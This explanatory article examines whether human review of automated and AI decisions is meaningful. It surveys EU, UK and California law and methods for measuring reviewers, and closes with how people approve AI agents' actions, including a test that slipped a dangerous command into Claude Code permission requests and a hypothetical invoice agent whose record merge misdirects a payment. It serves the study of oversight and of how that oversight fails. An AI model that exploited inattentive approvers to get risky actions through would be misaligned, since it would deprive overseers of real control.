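The judgment focuses on the proposal's influence rather than on the reviewer. If a bank nearly always follows the score, the decision is in effect made when the score is produced, even if an employee signs every refusal. The Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Nor did it decide whether the same reasoning applies to a score produced by a bank's own software. That reasoning is less necessary there, because the bank has both the score and the method and can't send the applicant to somebody else.

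### The UK's change from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU, but the UK Parliament has since rewritten Article 22 of its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively.

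British organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A British bank has less to gain from a token signature than an EU bank does, since it can lawfully make an ordinary refusal without involving a person. But if the law counted the signature as human involvement, the bank would still avoid having to provide these safeguards.

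The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, explains the test in its draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer must meet the criteria in every decision, so checking a sample isn't enough. The reviewer must also act before the organisation applies the decision to the person. In one example, software flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the attendance data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts that as meaningful involvement.

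Suppose software picks 20 of 500 job applicants and a manager carefully chooses one of the 20. Under the rule against spot checks, the manager has made a human decision about those 20, but the software alone has rejected the other 480. Many employers may be in this position. The ICO contacted more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

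The ICO could still change its criteria. It consulted on them until 29 May 2026 and was expected to publish the final version that summer, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a statutory code should follow in 2027, and courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations under Article 22D that declare whether a particular kind of case has meaningful human involvement, so they could declare that a 30-second check counts.

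### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 2027. This part applies to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

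If the reviewer fails any part of this definition, the rules cover the technology. For a significant decision, such as hiring someone or refusing them housing, the business must then give notice beforehand and explain the technology on request. It must also generally let people opt out, but in some cases it can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

California also passed a law in September 2026 on dismissals that AI makes alone. A law with that scope would probably not apply to a case like the one at Andon Market, where staff reviewed the AI manager's recommendation and carried out the dismissal themselves.

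### The AI Act's duties apply either way

Under the EU's AI Act, a company gains much less from claiming that a person decided, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems cover software that assists a decision as well as software that makes one. High-risk uses include hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not detecting financial fraud.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer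 must also tell those people that it is using the system.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them in the part of the omnibus package adopted on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

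### The tests side by side

| Test | Competence | Authority | Information considered | Timing | Records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU regulators' GDPR guidelines (2018) | Competent to change the decision | Can change the decision | All the relevant data | No fixed point, but the company must identify the stage | Extent and stage of human involvement, in the company's impact assessment |
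| UK regulator's draft (2026) | Trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Can influence the outcome, with discretion to alter the decision | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision applies to the person, every time | How the person took part |
| California's regulations | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision after analysing the information | The output and any other relevant information | Before the decision, by implication | None in the definition |
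| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Necessary competence, training and support | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | The output, which the reviewer must be able to interpret | While the system is in use | Automatic logs, normally for at least six months |

None of these tests sets a minimum time per case or a minimum number of overrides. All of them require the reviewer to have competence and authority, but they differ on what the reviewer has to read. In the earlier loan example, the software hadn't used the letter from the applicant's new employer. An officer who ignored the letter could satisfy a literal reading of the British draft, because the letter wasn't among the data behind the proposal. But the officer would not meet the EU guidelines or California's definition, because the letter was plainly relevant.

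### A credit officer who signs 200 refusals a day

Suppose a bank's own software proposes refusing loans, and a credit officer signs 200 of these refusals in an eight-hour day, an average of one every 2.4 minutes. The bank has trained her and lets her approve any loan. According to the bank's log, she opened the applicant's documents in 30 cases and spent eight minutes on each. Those 30 took four hours, which left about 85 seconds for each of the other 170, where she read only the score and the main reasons the software listed.

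| Test | The 30 files she opened | The 170 she didn't open | What is unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU regulators' GDPR guidelines | Probably human decisions | Probably automated | Whether courts would require her to open every file |
| SCHUFA judgment | Possibly automated | Probably automated, if the bank nearly always follows the score | Whether it covers a bank's own software, and whether agreeing after a careful review counts as drawing strongly on the score |
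| UK regulator's draft | Probably human decisions | Probably automated | The final wording of the guidance |
| California's regulations | Human decisions, if the rules apply | Probably automated, if the rules apply | How much analysis is enough |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | The same oversight duties | The same oversight duties | Whether a workload of 200 cases leaves her with the necessary support |

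California's rules would rarely apply to this bank, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial-privacy law covers. They would matter more to an employer or landlord whose staff worked the same way.

The 30 files she did open raise the hardest question, because she agreed with the software every time. If its proposals are nearly always right, a careful reviewer will nearly always agree with them, and her decisions will look the same as those of a reviewer who reads nothing. The regulators would distinguish the two by what each reviewer did. A court that applied SCHUFA only by checking how often refusals follow low scores could treat both as automated. A sensible reading would count the score as decisive only if the officer would have signed the refusal whatever the file contained, but the Court hasn't said so.

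For the other 170 applicants, EU and British law differ more in what they require of the bank than in how they classify the decision. An EU bank would need one of the three exceptions, and would probably argue that it needs automation to enter into loan contracts. A British bank could refuse these applicants automatically without making that argument, provided it didn't use sensitive data. Both banks would have to let applicants contest the refusal and ask for a person to review it.

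The bank could give the officer enough time instead. At eight minutes each, 200 files take almost 27 hours, so the bank would need more than three officers. Or it could admit that the 170 refusals are automated and have its staff review the cases of applicants who object. If one in ten objected, the 17 reviews would take about 2.3 hours, less than the four hours the officer now spends reading scores. But people who are wrongly refused don't always object, as Cigna's patients showed, so the bank should also check some uncontested refusals.

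### Whether a law can demand resistance to automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on its output. This duty falls first on the provider that designs the system. Because it concerns awareness, an officer who knows about the bias and still accepts a bad proposal hasn't broken it.

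That may seem weak, especially since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment didn't correct a discriminatory AI even after a warning. But a duty to resist the bias would be very hard to apply to a single case, because a careful reviewer will sometimes accept a wrong proposal, and nobody can tell from one mistake whether the cause was bias, bad luck or a misleading file. A law that punished each wrong acceptance would make reviewers nervous of accepting anything, so they would reject more correct proposals.

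Lawmakers can more reasonably require the conditions that help people resist bias. They can require an organisation to limit caseloads, show reviewers evidence from outside the software and let them disagree without a penalty. They can also require it to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes, since bias is easier to see across many cases than in one decision. The existing tests cover the reviewer's authority and training quite well but are much vaguer about workload, although the credit officer's main problem is a lack of time.

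### What evidence would show compliance

A signature and a timestamp prove only that somebody clicked. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, describes a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, which version of the model made the recommendation, and whether the clinician could still intervene. Another contributor, Royce Priem, replied that nobody can reconstruct some of these facts afterwards, so the system has to record them at the time. Forum posts have no legal authority, but the point about timing is sound. For example, a bank that updates its software every month can't later show an auditor an old screen unless it saved a copy.

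For each refusal, the credit officer's bank could keep:

- the proposal, the score and the version of the software,
- the documents available to her and the ones she opened,
- her own reason for the decision, and any judgement she recorded before seeing the proposal,
- the time she spent, and whether she could still change the outcome.

It would also need records about the job as a whole, such as her training, her daily caseload, and what happened when she overrode a proposal. The Amsterdam court criticized Uber over this kind of evidence.

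The override rate means little by itself, although it is easy to count. Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of its refusals, and the officer catches 60% of those errors while wrongly overriding 1% of the correct refusals. She would override about four proposals in a day of 200, and only about one day in 80 would pass without an override. If the software were wrong in 0.2% of its refusals, and she still caught 60% of the errors but wrongly overrode only 0.1% of the correct refusals, nearly two days in three would pass without one. A regulator can't conclude much from her 200 signatures without knowing how often the software is wrong.

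Detailed records can also harm the officer. The time she spends on each file is her personal data, and a manager could use it to push her to work faster. The bank could avoid this by giving individual timings only to its auditors. But keeping too few records would hurt applicants. Ponce Del Castillo warns that removing a company's duty to document its processing can make violations harder for individuals to prove. An applicant sees only the refusal letter, and can't know whether the officer opened the file unless the bank recorded it.

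## Testing whether the reviewer decides, and still can

Walker and colleagues report that Premier League referees changed 95% of the decisions they reviewed at the pitchside monitor. If the VAR's advice is right 95% of the time, a referee with perfect judgement would accept only the good advice and so change 95% of the decisions. A referee who never looked at the screen and accepted 95% of all advice at random would produce the same figure.

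The table compares three reviewers who each receive 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. All three override 50 proposals.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals rejected | Correct proposals rejected | Wrong final decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect judge | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly good judge | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Accepts 95% at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |

If nobody reviewed the proposals, there would be 50 wrong decisions, so the random reviewer nearly doubles the errors. An organisation that counted only overrides couldn't tell this person from the perfect judge.

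### What an override rate can prove

In the symbols of the break-even rule, where *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful-override rate,

override rate = *c* × *e* + *w* × (1 − *e*).

The override rate alone isn't enough to work out all three unknowns. But if the organisation knows the AI's error rate, *e*, from another source, it can use the override rate to put limits on the other two. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer overrides 1% of its proposals, the reviewer catches at most a fifth of its mistakes, even if every override is right. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer overrides 10% of its proposals, at least four in five overrides are mistaken.

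Ghanem (2026) goes further in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, arguing that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing. That suspicion is sensible after a year without an override but too harsh after a week, since the credit officer in the previous section could review a very accurate AI carefully and still go whole days without overriding it.

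From 2014, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on their answers in an interview. The profile determined what help they could get. Clerks could change it, but they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Whether the clerks were rubber-stamping depends on how often the software was wrong. If it put 20% of people in the wrong profile, they were, because they can't have corrected more than one mistake in 20. If it put 0.5% in the wrong profile, they might have corrected nearly all of its mistakes.

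I think the pessimistic reading is more likely, but mainly because of evidence other than the override rate. Panoptykon pointed to clerks' lack of time, their fear of trouble with supervisors and their belief that the computer was objective. The override rate could also have missed some of the clerks' influence, because a clerk who expected a bad profile might have recorded an interview answer more generously instead of overriding the result. To settle the matter, the job centres could have asked experienced advisers to assess a sample of people without seeing their profiles.

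### What the reviewer has to be able to do

An organisation should decide what would count as success before choosing a test. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and reaching better results together than either the person or the AI could alone. They judge all three by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe.

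Each form needs different evidence. The hospital has to test a radiologist without the AI to find out whether she could take over during a breakdown. It has to measure what share of the AI's errors she catches to find out whether she detects them. It needs error rates on comparable cases for her alone, the AI alone and the two combined to show that they work better together.

### Seeded cases

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to give the reviewer some proposals that the organisation knows are wrong. A bank could add 40 wrong refusals to a loan officer's queue over three months. If she rejects 30 of them, her measured catch rate is 75%. With 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%, so the bank can't tell whether she is fairly good or very good. With 160 cases and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 68% to 81%.

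Some seeded cases should be correct refusals, so that the bank can measure how often she wrongly overrides the software. If the software decides which cases she sees, the bank should also seed a few bad cases that trigger no alert, to test whether she notices them.

How the bank chooses the wrong proposals matters, because those a colleague invents may be easier to spot than the software's own mistakes. A colleague might attach a refusal to a spotless file, whereas the software usually errs on files that contain something worrying. To detect this problem, Ghanem proposes the ratio of the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors to their miss rate on errors from an independent source. If the officer misses 50% of the software's own mistakes but only 25% of the invented ones, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means that the software's mistakes are no harder for her to catch than the invented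 ones. Ghanem's article reports no new experiment, so it doesn't show what ratio is usual for loan officers. The safest approach is to build most seeded cases from real mistakes that were discovered later.

Seeding also changes the reviewer's work. If the officer handles 2,000 real proposals and 20 of them are wrong, adding 40 wrong ones triples the number of mistakes she sees. This may make her more alert and raise her catch rate above what it was before the test. Ghanem counts this as a benefit, citing research in which experts lost vigilance when automation was reliably right and recovered it when its reliability varied. The bank can keep this benefit and measure her usual catch rate accurately by seeding all the time instead of for one month before an audit.

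The organisation has to make sure that no decision on a seeded case takes effect. A loan system can hold a letter until it has checked that the applicant exists, but a hospital shouldn't put a false result into a real patient's record, so it should use old scans under invented names. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, though not which ones. The organisation also needs to replace the cases regularly, before reviewers start to recognise them.

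### Blind second review

Seeded cases measure how a reviewer handles mistakes that the organisation already knows about. A blind second review can find mistakes it doesn't know about. A second person decides a sample of the first reviewer's cases using the same evidence, but without seeing the AI's proposal or the first reviewer's decision.

Sampling overrides more heavily than acceptances makes sense because there are fewer of them. Suppose the first reviewer overrode 50 of 1,000 proposals and accepted 950. The second reviewer decides all 50 overridden cases and one in five of the accepted ones, or 190, and a third person settles any disagreement. Together they conclude that 35 of the overrides were right and that 6 of the 190 accepted proposals were wrong.

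Multiplying the 6 by five gives an estimate of 30 wrong proposals that got through. The AI therefore made about 65 mistakes, and the reviewer caught 35 of them, or 54%. She also wrongly overrode 15 of about 935 correct proposals, or 1.6%. Her overrides corrected 35 decisions and spoiled 15, so she passes the break-even test.

The 54% catch rate is a rough estimate because it depends on only six cases. The number of mistakes that got through could plausibly be between 14 and 64, which gives a catch rate from 35% to 71%. The count of right and wrong overrides is more reliable because the second reviewer looked at all of them.

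If the second reviewer gets 3% of cases wrong, she will wrongly disagree with about six of the 190 accepted decisions. Without a third person to settle the disagreements, the bank could blame the first reviewer for the second reviewer's mistakes. Later events can sometimes settle them better than another colleague can, as when a biopsy shows whether a suspected cancer was real.

A second opinion can show how far the AI's proposal influences reviewers, even on judgements such as whether a tackle was reckless, where it can't show who was right. If reviewers who see the proposal agree with it 98% of the time, and equally skilled people who don't see it reach the same answer in 85% of cases, the proposal is changing about one decision in eight. Whether that is good depends on what the disagreements are about, so somebody has to read those cases.

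### Time and attention

Decision time is easier to measure than either of these, and it can show that a decision was too quick for a real review. The organisation times competent people as they decide a varied set of cases without hurrying, then counts how many everyday decisions are faster than the fastest careful one. The Cigna doctors' 1.2 seconds per claim would fail by any standard. An average can hide rushed decisions, as it did for the credit officer who spent eight minutes on each of 30 files and about 85 seconds on each of the rest.

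A long decision doesn't prove that the reviewer was thinking. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* describes an experiment in which people looked for defects alongside a robot. They caught fewer defects later in the task, after seeing that the robot had flagged many correctly, although they thought they were paying just as much attention. The researchers suggest that people were looking without taking in what they saw. Linda Onnasch, the study's senior author, said that it is easy to track where a person looks but much harder to tell whether they process what they see.

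Comparing the time the same reviewer spends on right and wrong proposals is more informative. The sleep technologists mentioned earlier took longer over wrong suggestions than over right ones. If a loan officer spends the same 90 seconds on seeded mistakes as on correct proposals, and accepts both, she probably isn't noticing the mistakes. Time should never be the only test, since an expert may spot an obvious error in five seconds.

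### Measuring how much the outcome depends on the reviewer

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) instead measure how much of the final decision remains uncertain once we know the automation's output. Any uncertainty that remains must come from the person.

They measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. A decision that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and one whose outcome is certain has an entropy of 0. For a system that makes a single yes-or-no proposal, the person's share of responsibility is

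*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *Y* is the proposal, *Z* is the final decision, *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the decision beforehand, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty left after the proposal is known. A score of 0 means that the proposal completely determines the decision. A score of 1 means that the decision is independent of it.

Take software that proposes "lend" and "refuse" equally often, and an officer who follows each kind of proposal 95% of the time. Before anyone sees the proposal, the outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards, the remaining uncertainty is

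−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits.

So about 0.29 of the uncertainty is left to the officer. This is much more than the 5% of proposals she overrides, because the proposal can't be used to predict which ones she will override. If she followed 99% of the proposals, her score would be about 0.08.

Douer and Meyer say that they measure the person's average causal contribution, not moral or legal responsibility, so the name "responsibility" is misleading if one takes it to mean merit or blame. An officer who ignored the proposal and tossed a coin would get the maximum score of 1, while one who always did the opposite of the proposal would get 0, even though she reversed every decision. The perfect judge and the random acceptor from the start of this section would get equal scores.

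The score also depends on the mix of cases. If 90% of the proposals were refusals, an officer who still followed 95% of each kind would score 0.49 instead of 0.29. A bank therefore shouldn't use it to rank branches that receive different kinds of applications.

The measure is more useful before a system is built. Douer and Meyer modelled a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. They assumed that the operator has some independent information, knows how good the automation is, and combines that information perfectly with the automation's classification. Although the operator could always reject the classification, the operator's score fell below 0.2 when the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. At three times as good, the score was close to 0.

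These operators deferred because that gave the best results, not because they were lazy or biased. Their low scores show that the system's designers couldn't count on them as an independent check. Operators who weighed mistakes very differently from the designers, for instance because they were far more worried about hitting civilians, relied less on the automation and scored higher.

I am less convinced by another of the model's results, that an operator who must approve each attack may have the same score as one who can only veto it. The model leaves out time, and an operator who is busy or asleep can't veto an attack. It also assumes that people and systems don't change, which rules out learning, boredom and loss of skill. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) later demonstrated the measure as a proof of concept and left more complex automation to future work.

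### Whether the reviewer could still do the job alone

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators who no longer control an industrial plant by hand gradually lose the ability to do so. Yet designers expect them to take over when the automation fails, which is when the plant is behaving most strangely and the operator needs the most skill. She also pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had learned their skills by controlling plants by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have that advantage.

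A reviewer's loss of skill matters even when the AI is running. A doctor who can no longer recognise a small growth in the bowel can't tell when the software has missed one.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after this software came into routine use. They looked only at the 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without it.

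The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients (226 of 795) before the software arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

Other explanations are possible, because the study compared two periods and didn't randomise anyone. The patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, and detection can vary with the season. Also, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas once the clinics had it, the detection rate among patients examined without it would fall without any loss of skill.

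Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design for this question in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a rough substitute for the adenoma rate.

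| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, who didn't all perform the same share of the examinations in each phase.

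This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The software also hadn't changed how many polyps they found, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about any of the three.

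By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors in Kraków who had trained with detection software scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

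Baseball provides clearer evidence of a loss. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, studied professional umpires whose leagues gave them an automated system for calling balls and strikes and later took it away. The umpires were more accurate with the system, but after they lost it, their accuracy fell well below its level before they had used it. Accuracy fell more for those who had used the system longer. Umpires who had worked a full season with it hadn't fully recovered by the end of the next season.

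Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain all of this. The pandemic cancelled a season, which gave Cho a comparison group of umpires who had also stopped making calls but hadn't relied on a machine, and he used it to reject disuse as the only cause. Umpires may also have learned the machine's strike zone, which can differ from the one people call, and kept using it, but that wouldn't explain why they also got worse at judging whether runners were safe. A general habit of paying less attention would fit both findings.

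The umpires may be an extreme case because they heard the machine's answer on every pitch, whereas the Norwegian doctors still had to search the whole bowel themselves. In tennis, where officials called the ball before Hawk-Eye could correct them, Almog and colleagues found no fall in accuracy. These comparisons suggest that people keep more of their skill when they still perform the task, though the jobs differ in too many other ways for this to be proof.

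### Ways to keep the skill

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't acceptable. Ghanem similarly recommends that organisations using AI schedule practice without it and regularly measure the reviewer's unaided catch rate.

| Remedy | Advantage | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled work without the AI | Practises the whole task on real cases | Those cases lose the AI's help |
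| Practice on past cases | Harms nobody and gives immediate feedback | Takes paid time, and people know it's an exercise |
| Reviewer decides before seeing the proposal | Practises on every case | Reviewers may then ignore good proposals |
| Machine checks the decision afterwards | Practises on every case | Reviewers may shift towards less embarrassing mistakes |

The Norwegian figures show that the effect of working without AI can depend on a doctor's experience. Judging from the difference between the first two phases, an inexperienced doctor who did 50 colonoscopies a year without the software would find polyps in about four fewer patients. An experienced doctor would see no measurable drop. A clinic could therefore schedule regular days without AI for its experienced staff and use recorded examinations for the others.

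None of these studies tested whether scheduled practice prevents the loss, so a clinic that adopts it should measure the result. Waiting for a decline before retraining people would be unwise, given how slowly the umpires recovered.

Ghanem's condition that a reviewer must be able to perform the task unaided seems too strict for some jobs, because some skills aren't worth keeping. A loan officer can notice that a payslip belongs to somebody else even if she can't estimate default risk better than the software. She needs to be able to check the evidence, and the bank should test whether she can. If the bank also expects her to decide loans when the software is down, it has to test that separately.

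### Triggers for changing the arrangement

Test results are easy to explain away, particularly for managers who have just bought the software, so an organisation should decide in advance which results would trigger a change. The table gives possible triggers for the bank's loan refusals. The numbers are examples, and another organisation would choose its own based on how serious its mistakes would be.

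| What the bank measures | Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each officer's catch rate on 40 seeded mistakes a quarter | Fewer than 27 caught | Test again, then check her caseload and screen, and retrain her |
| Decision time | More than 10% of decisions are faster than any careful one | Hire reviewers, or send them fewer cases |
| Unaided performance on past cases | Ten points below the officer's earlier score | Schedule work without the AI |
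| Sample of cases just outside the range that officers review | As many mistakes as inside the range | Change the threshold so that officers see these cases |
| Blind second review | Overrides do more harm than good for two quarters running | Let the software decide this type of case, with human review on request |
| The software's error rate | It doubles, or the supplier changes the model | Officers decide without proposals until the bank has repeated the tests |

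A trigger can produce false alarms and misses. An officer who catches 75% of mistakes will, by chance, catch fewer than 27 out of 40 about one time in ten. An officer whose true catch rate has slipped to 60% will fall below 27 about four times in five. Lowering the trigger to 24 would reduce the false alarm rate to about 1%, but the bank would then miss the decline more than half the time. The trigger of 27 makes sense if the first response is only another 40 cases, but the bank should want stronger evidence before taking someone off the job.

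A low catch rate doesn't always mean the officers need retraining. If they all miss the same kind of mistake, the screen probably hides the evidence or the software makes convincing mistakes. Gaube and colleagues therefore include redesigning the task and retraining the AI among the possible interventions. These changes are jobs for people who see results across many cases, and a single officer may have no way to request them unless the bank provides one.

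The triggers should be able to return a decision to people as well as hand it to the software. A bank that hands a type of refusal to the software because its officers were adding errors should take it back if the software gets worse or the applicants change. But once officers stop reviewing these refusals, the bank can no longer use their overrides to spot a problem. It should keep sending a small random sample to officers who don't see the software's answer, and compare their decisions with the software's every quarter. If the officers begin to do better than the software, they should get the decision back. They will be in practice because they have been deciding cases all along.

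## Approving the actions of AI agents in companies

A loan officer reviewing a proposed refusal makes one decision about one file, but an employee supervising an AI agent may have to make hundreds of decisions a day, because the agent works in small steps and can ask permission before each one. For example, a wholesaler might use an agent to process suppliers' invoices. The agent opens an invoice, matches it to an order, updates the supplier's record, writes to the supplier if something is wrong, and pays. Someone in the accounts department approves its actions.

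Most actions an agent asks to take are trivial on their own, but a mistake in one may cause damage many steps later. For example, an agent might ask to merge the records of two suppliers with similar names, which looks like tidying up. Forty steps later, it asks to pay an invoice. This request also looks fine, because the amount is right and the name is familiar, but the merged record contains the other company's bank details.

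Agents already do a lot of office work. According to OpenAI figures for June, cited in *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026), agents produced 64% of the output that business customers got from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. But the best evidence on approving their actions comes from programming, an easier case than most because people can test code before using it and restore an older version afterwards.

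### How people answer permission requests

Anthropic designed Claude Code, its programming agent, to ask users before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the referees who changed 95% of their decisions, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are paying attention.

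Anthropic ran a test in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The real catch rate may be higher, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support a feature that replaces these approvals. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had little at stake throughout, though those who got through 50 requests may have been faster to click from the start.

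Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in.

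That is plausible, but not every interruption catches a mistake. When Anthropic sorted the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more steering.

The change also moves the arrangement outside levels 3 to 5 on the scale of automation, because the agent continues if the user looks away. A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds and is easy to watch. But by January 2026 about one turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

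### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their number of pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

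The company reached its target after ten months. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Review changed as a result:

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
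| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

People did more review work, even though they commented on a smaller share of changes. If these percentages start from the same months as the volume figures, there were 310 changes at the end for every 100 at the start. People commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled.

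The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and developers weren't especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had been catching little. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so reviewers at other firms may face less pressure.

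He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. Otherwise, whether a change gets reviewed depends on how busy the reviewers are.

A company could instead require more human review, as Amazon reportedly did with the sign-off rule for junior engineers mentioned in the first section. The Financial Times reported the rule in March 2026, after a series of outages, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and none involved AI-written code.

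Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, presents this denial alongside an internal note that CNBC obtained. In the note, a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. It remains unclear whether the sign-off rule ever existed.

A company that wants such a rule should first work out how much time reviews will take. Suppose a senior engineer signs off the work of five juniors and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviews would take about 1.7 hours a day at the output He and colleagues measured before the target (21 changes per developer a month). They would take 3.5 hours a day at the output measured in April 2026 (44 a month), on top of the senior engineer's own work.

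The two reported measures also select changes by different criteria. A sign-off rule depends on who made the change and with what tool, so it covers a junior engineer's AI-assisted spelling correction but not a senior engineer's change to the checkout page. Friction for critical systems depends on what the change could break, which makes better use of an expert's time.

### What each design asks of the person

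| Design | What the person does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | Answers each request as it arrives | Attention runs out |
| Approve consequential actions | Studies a few requests closely | Someone has to sort the actions correctly |
| Approve a plan in advance | Judges the aim and the method before work starts | The work may depart from the plan |
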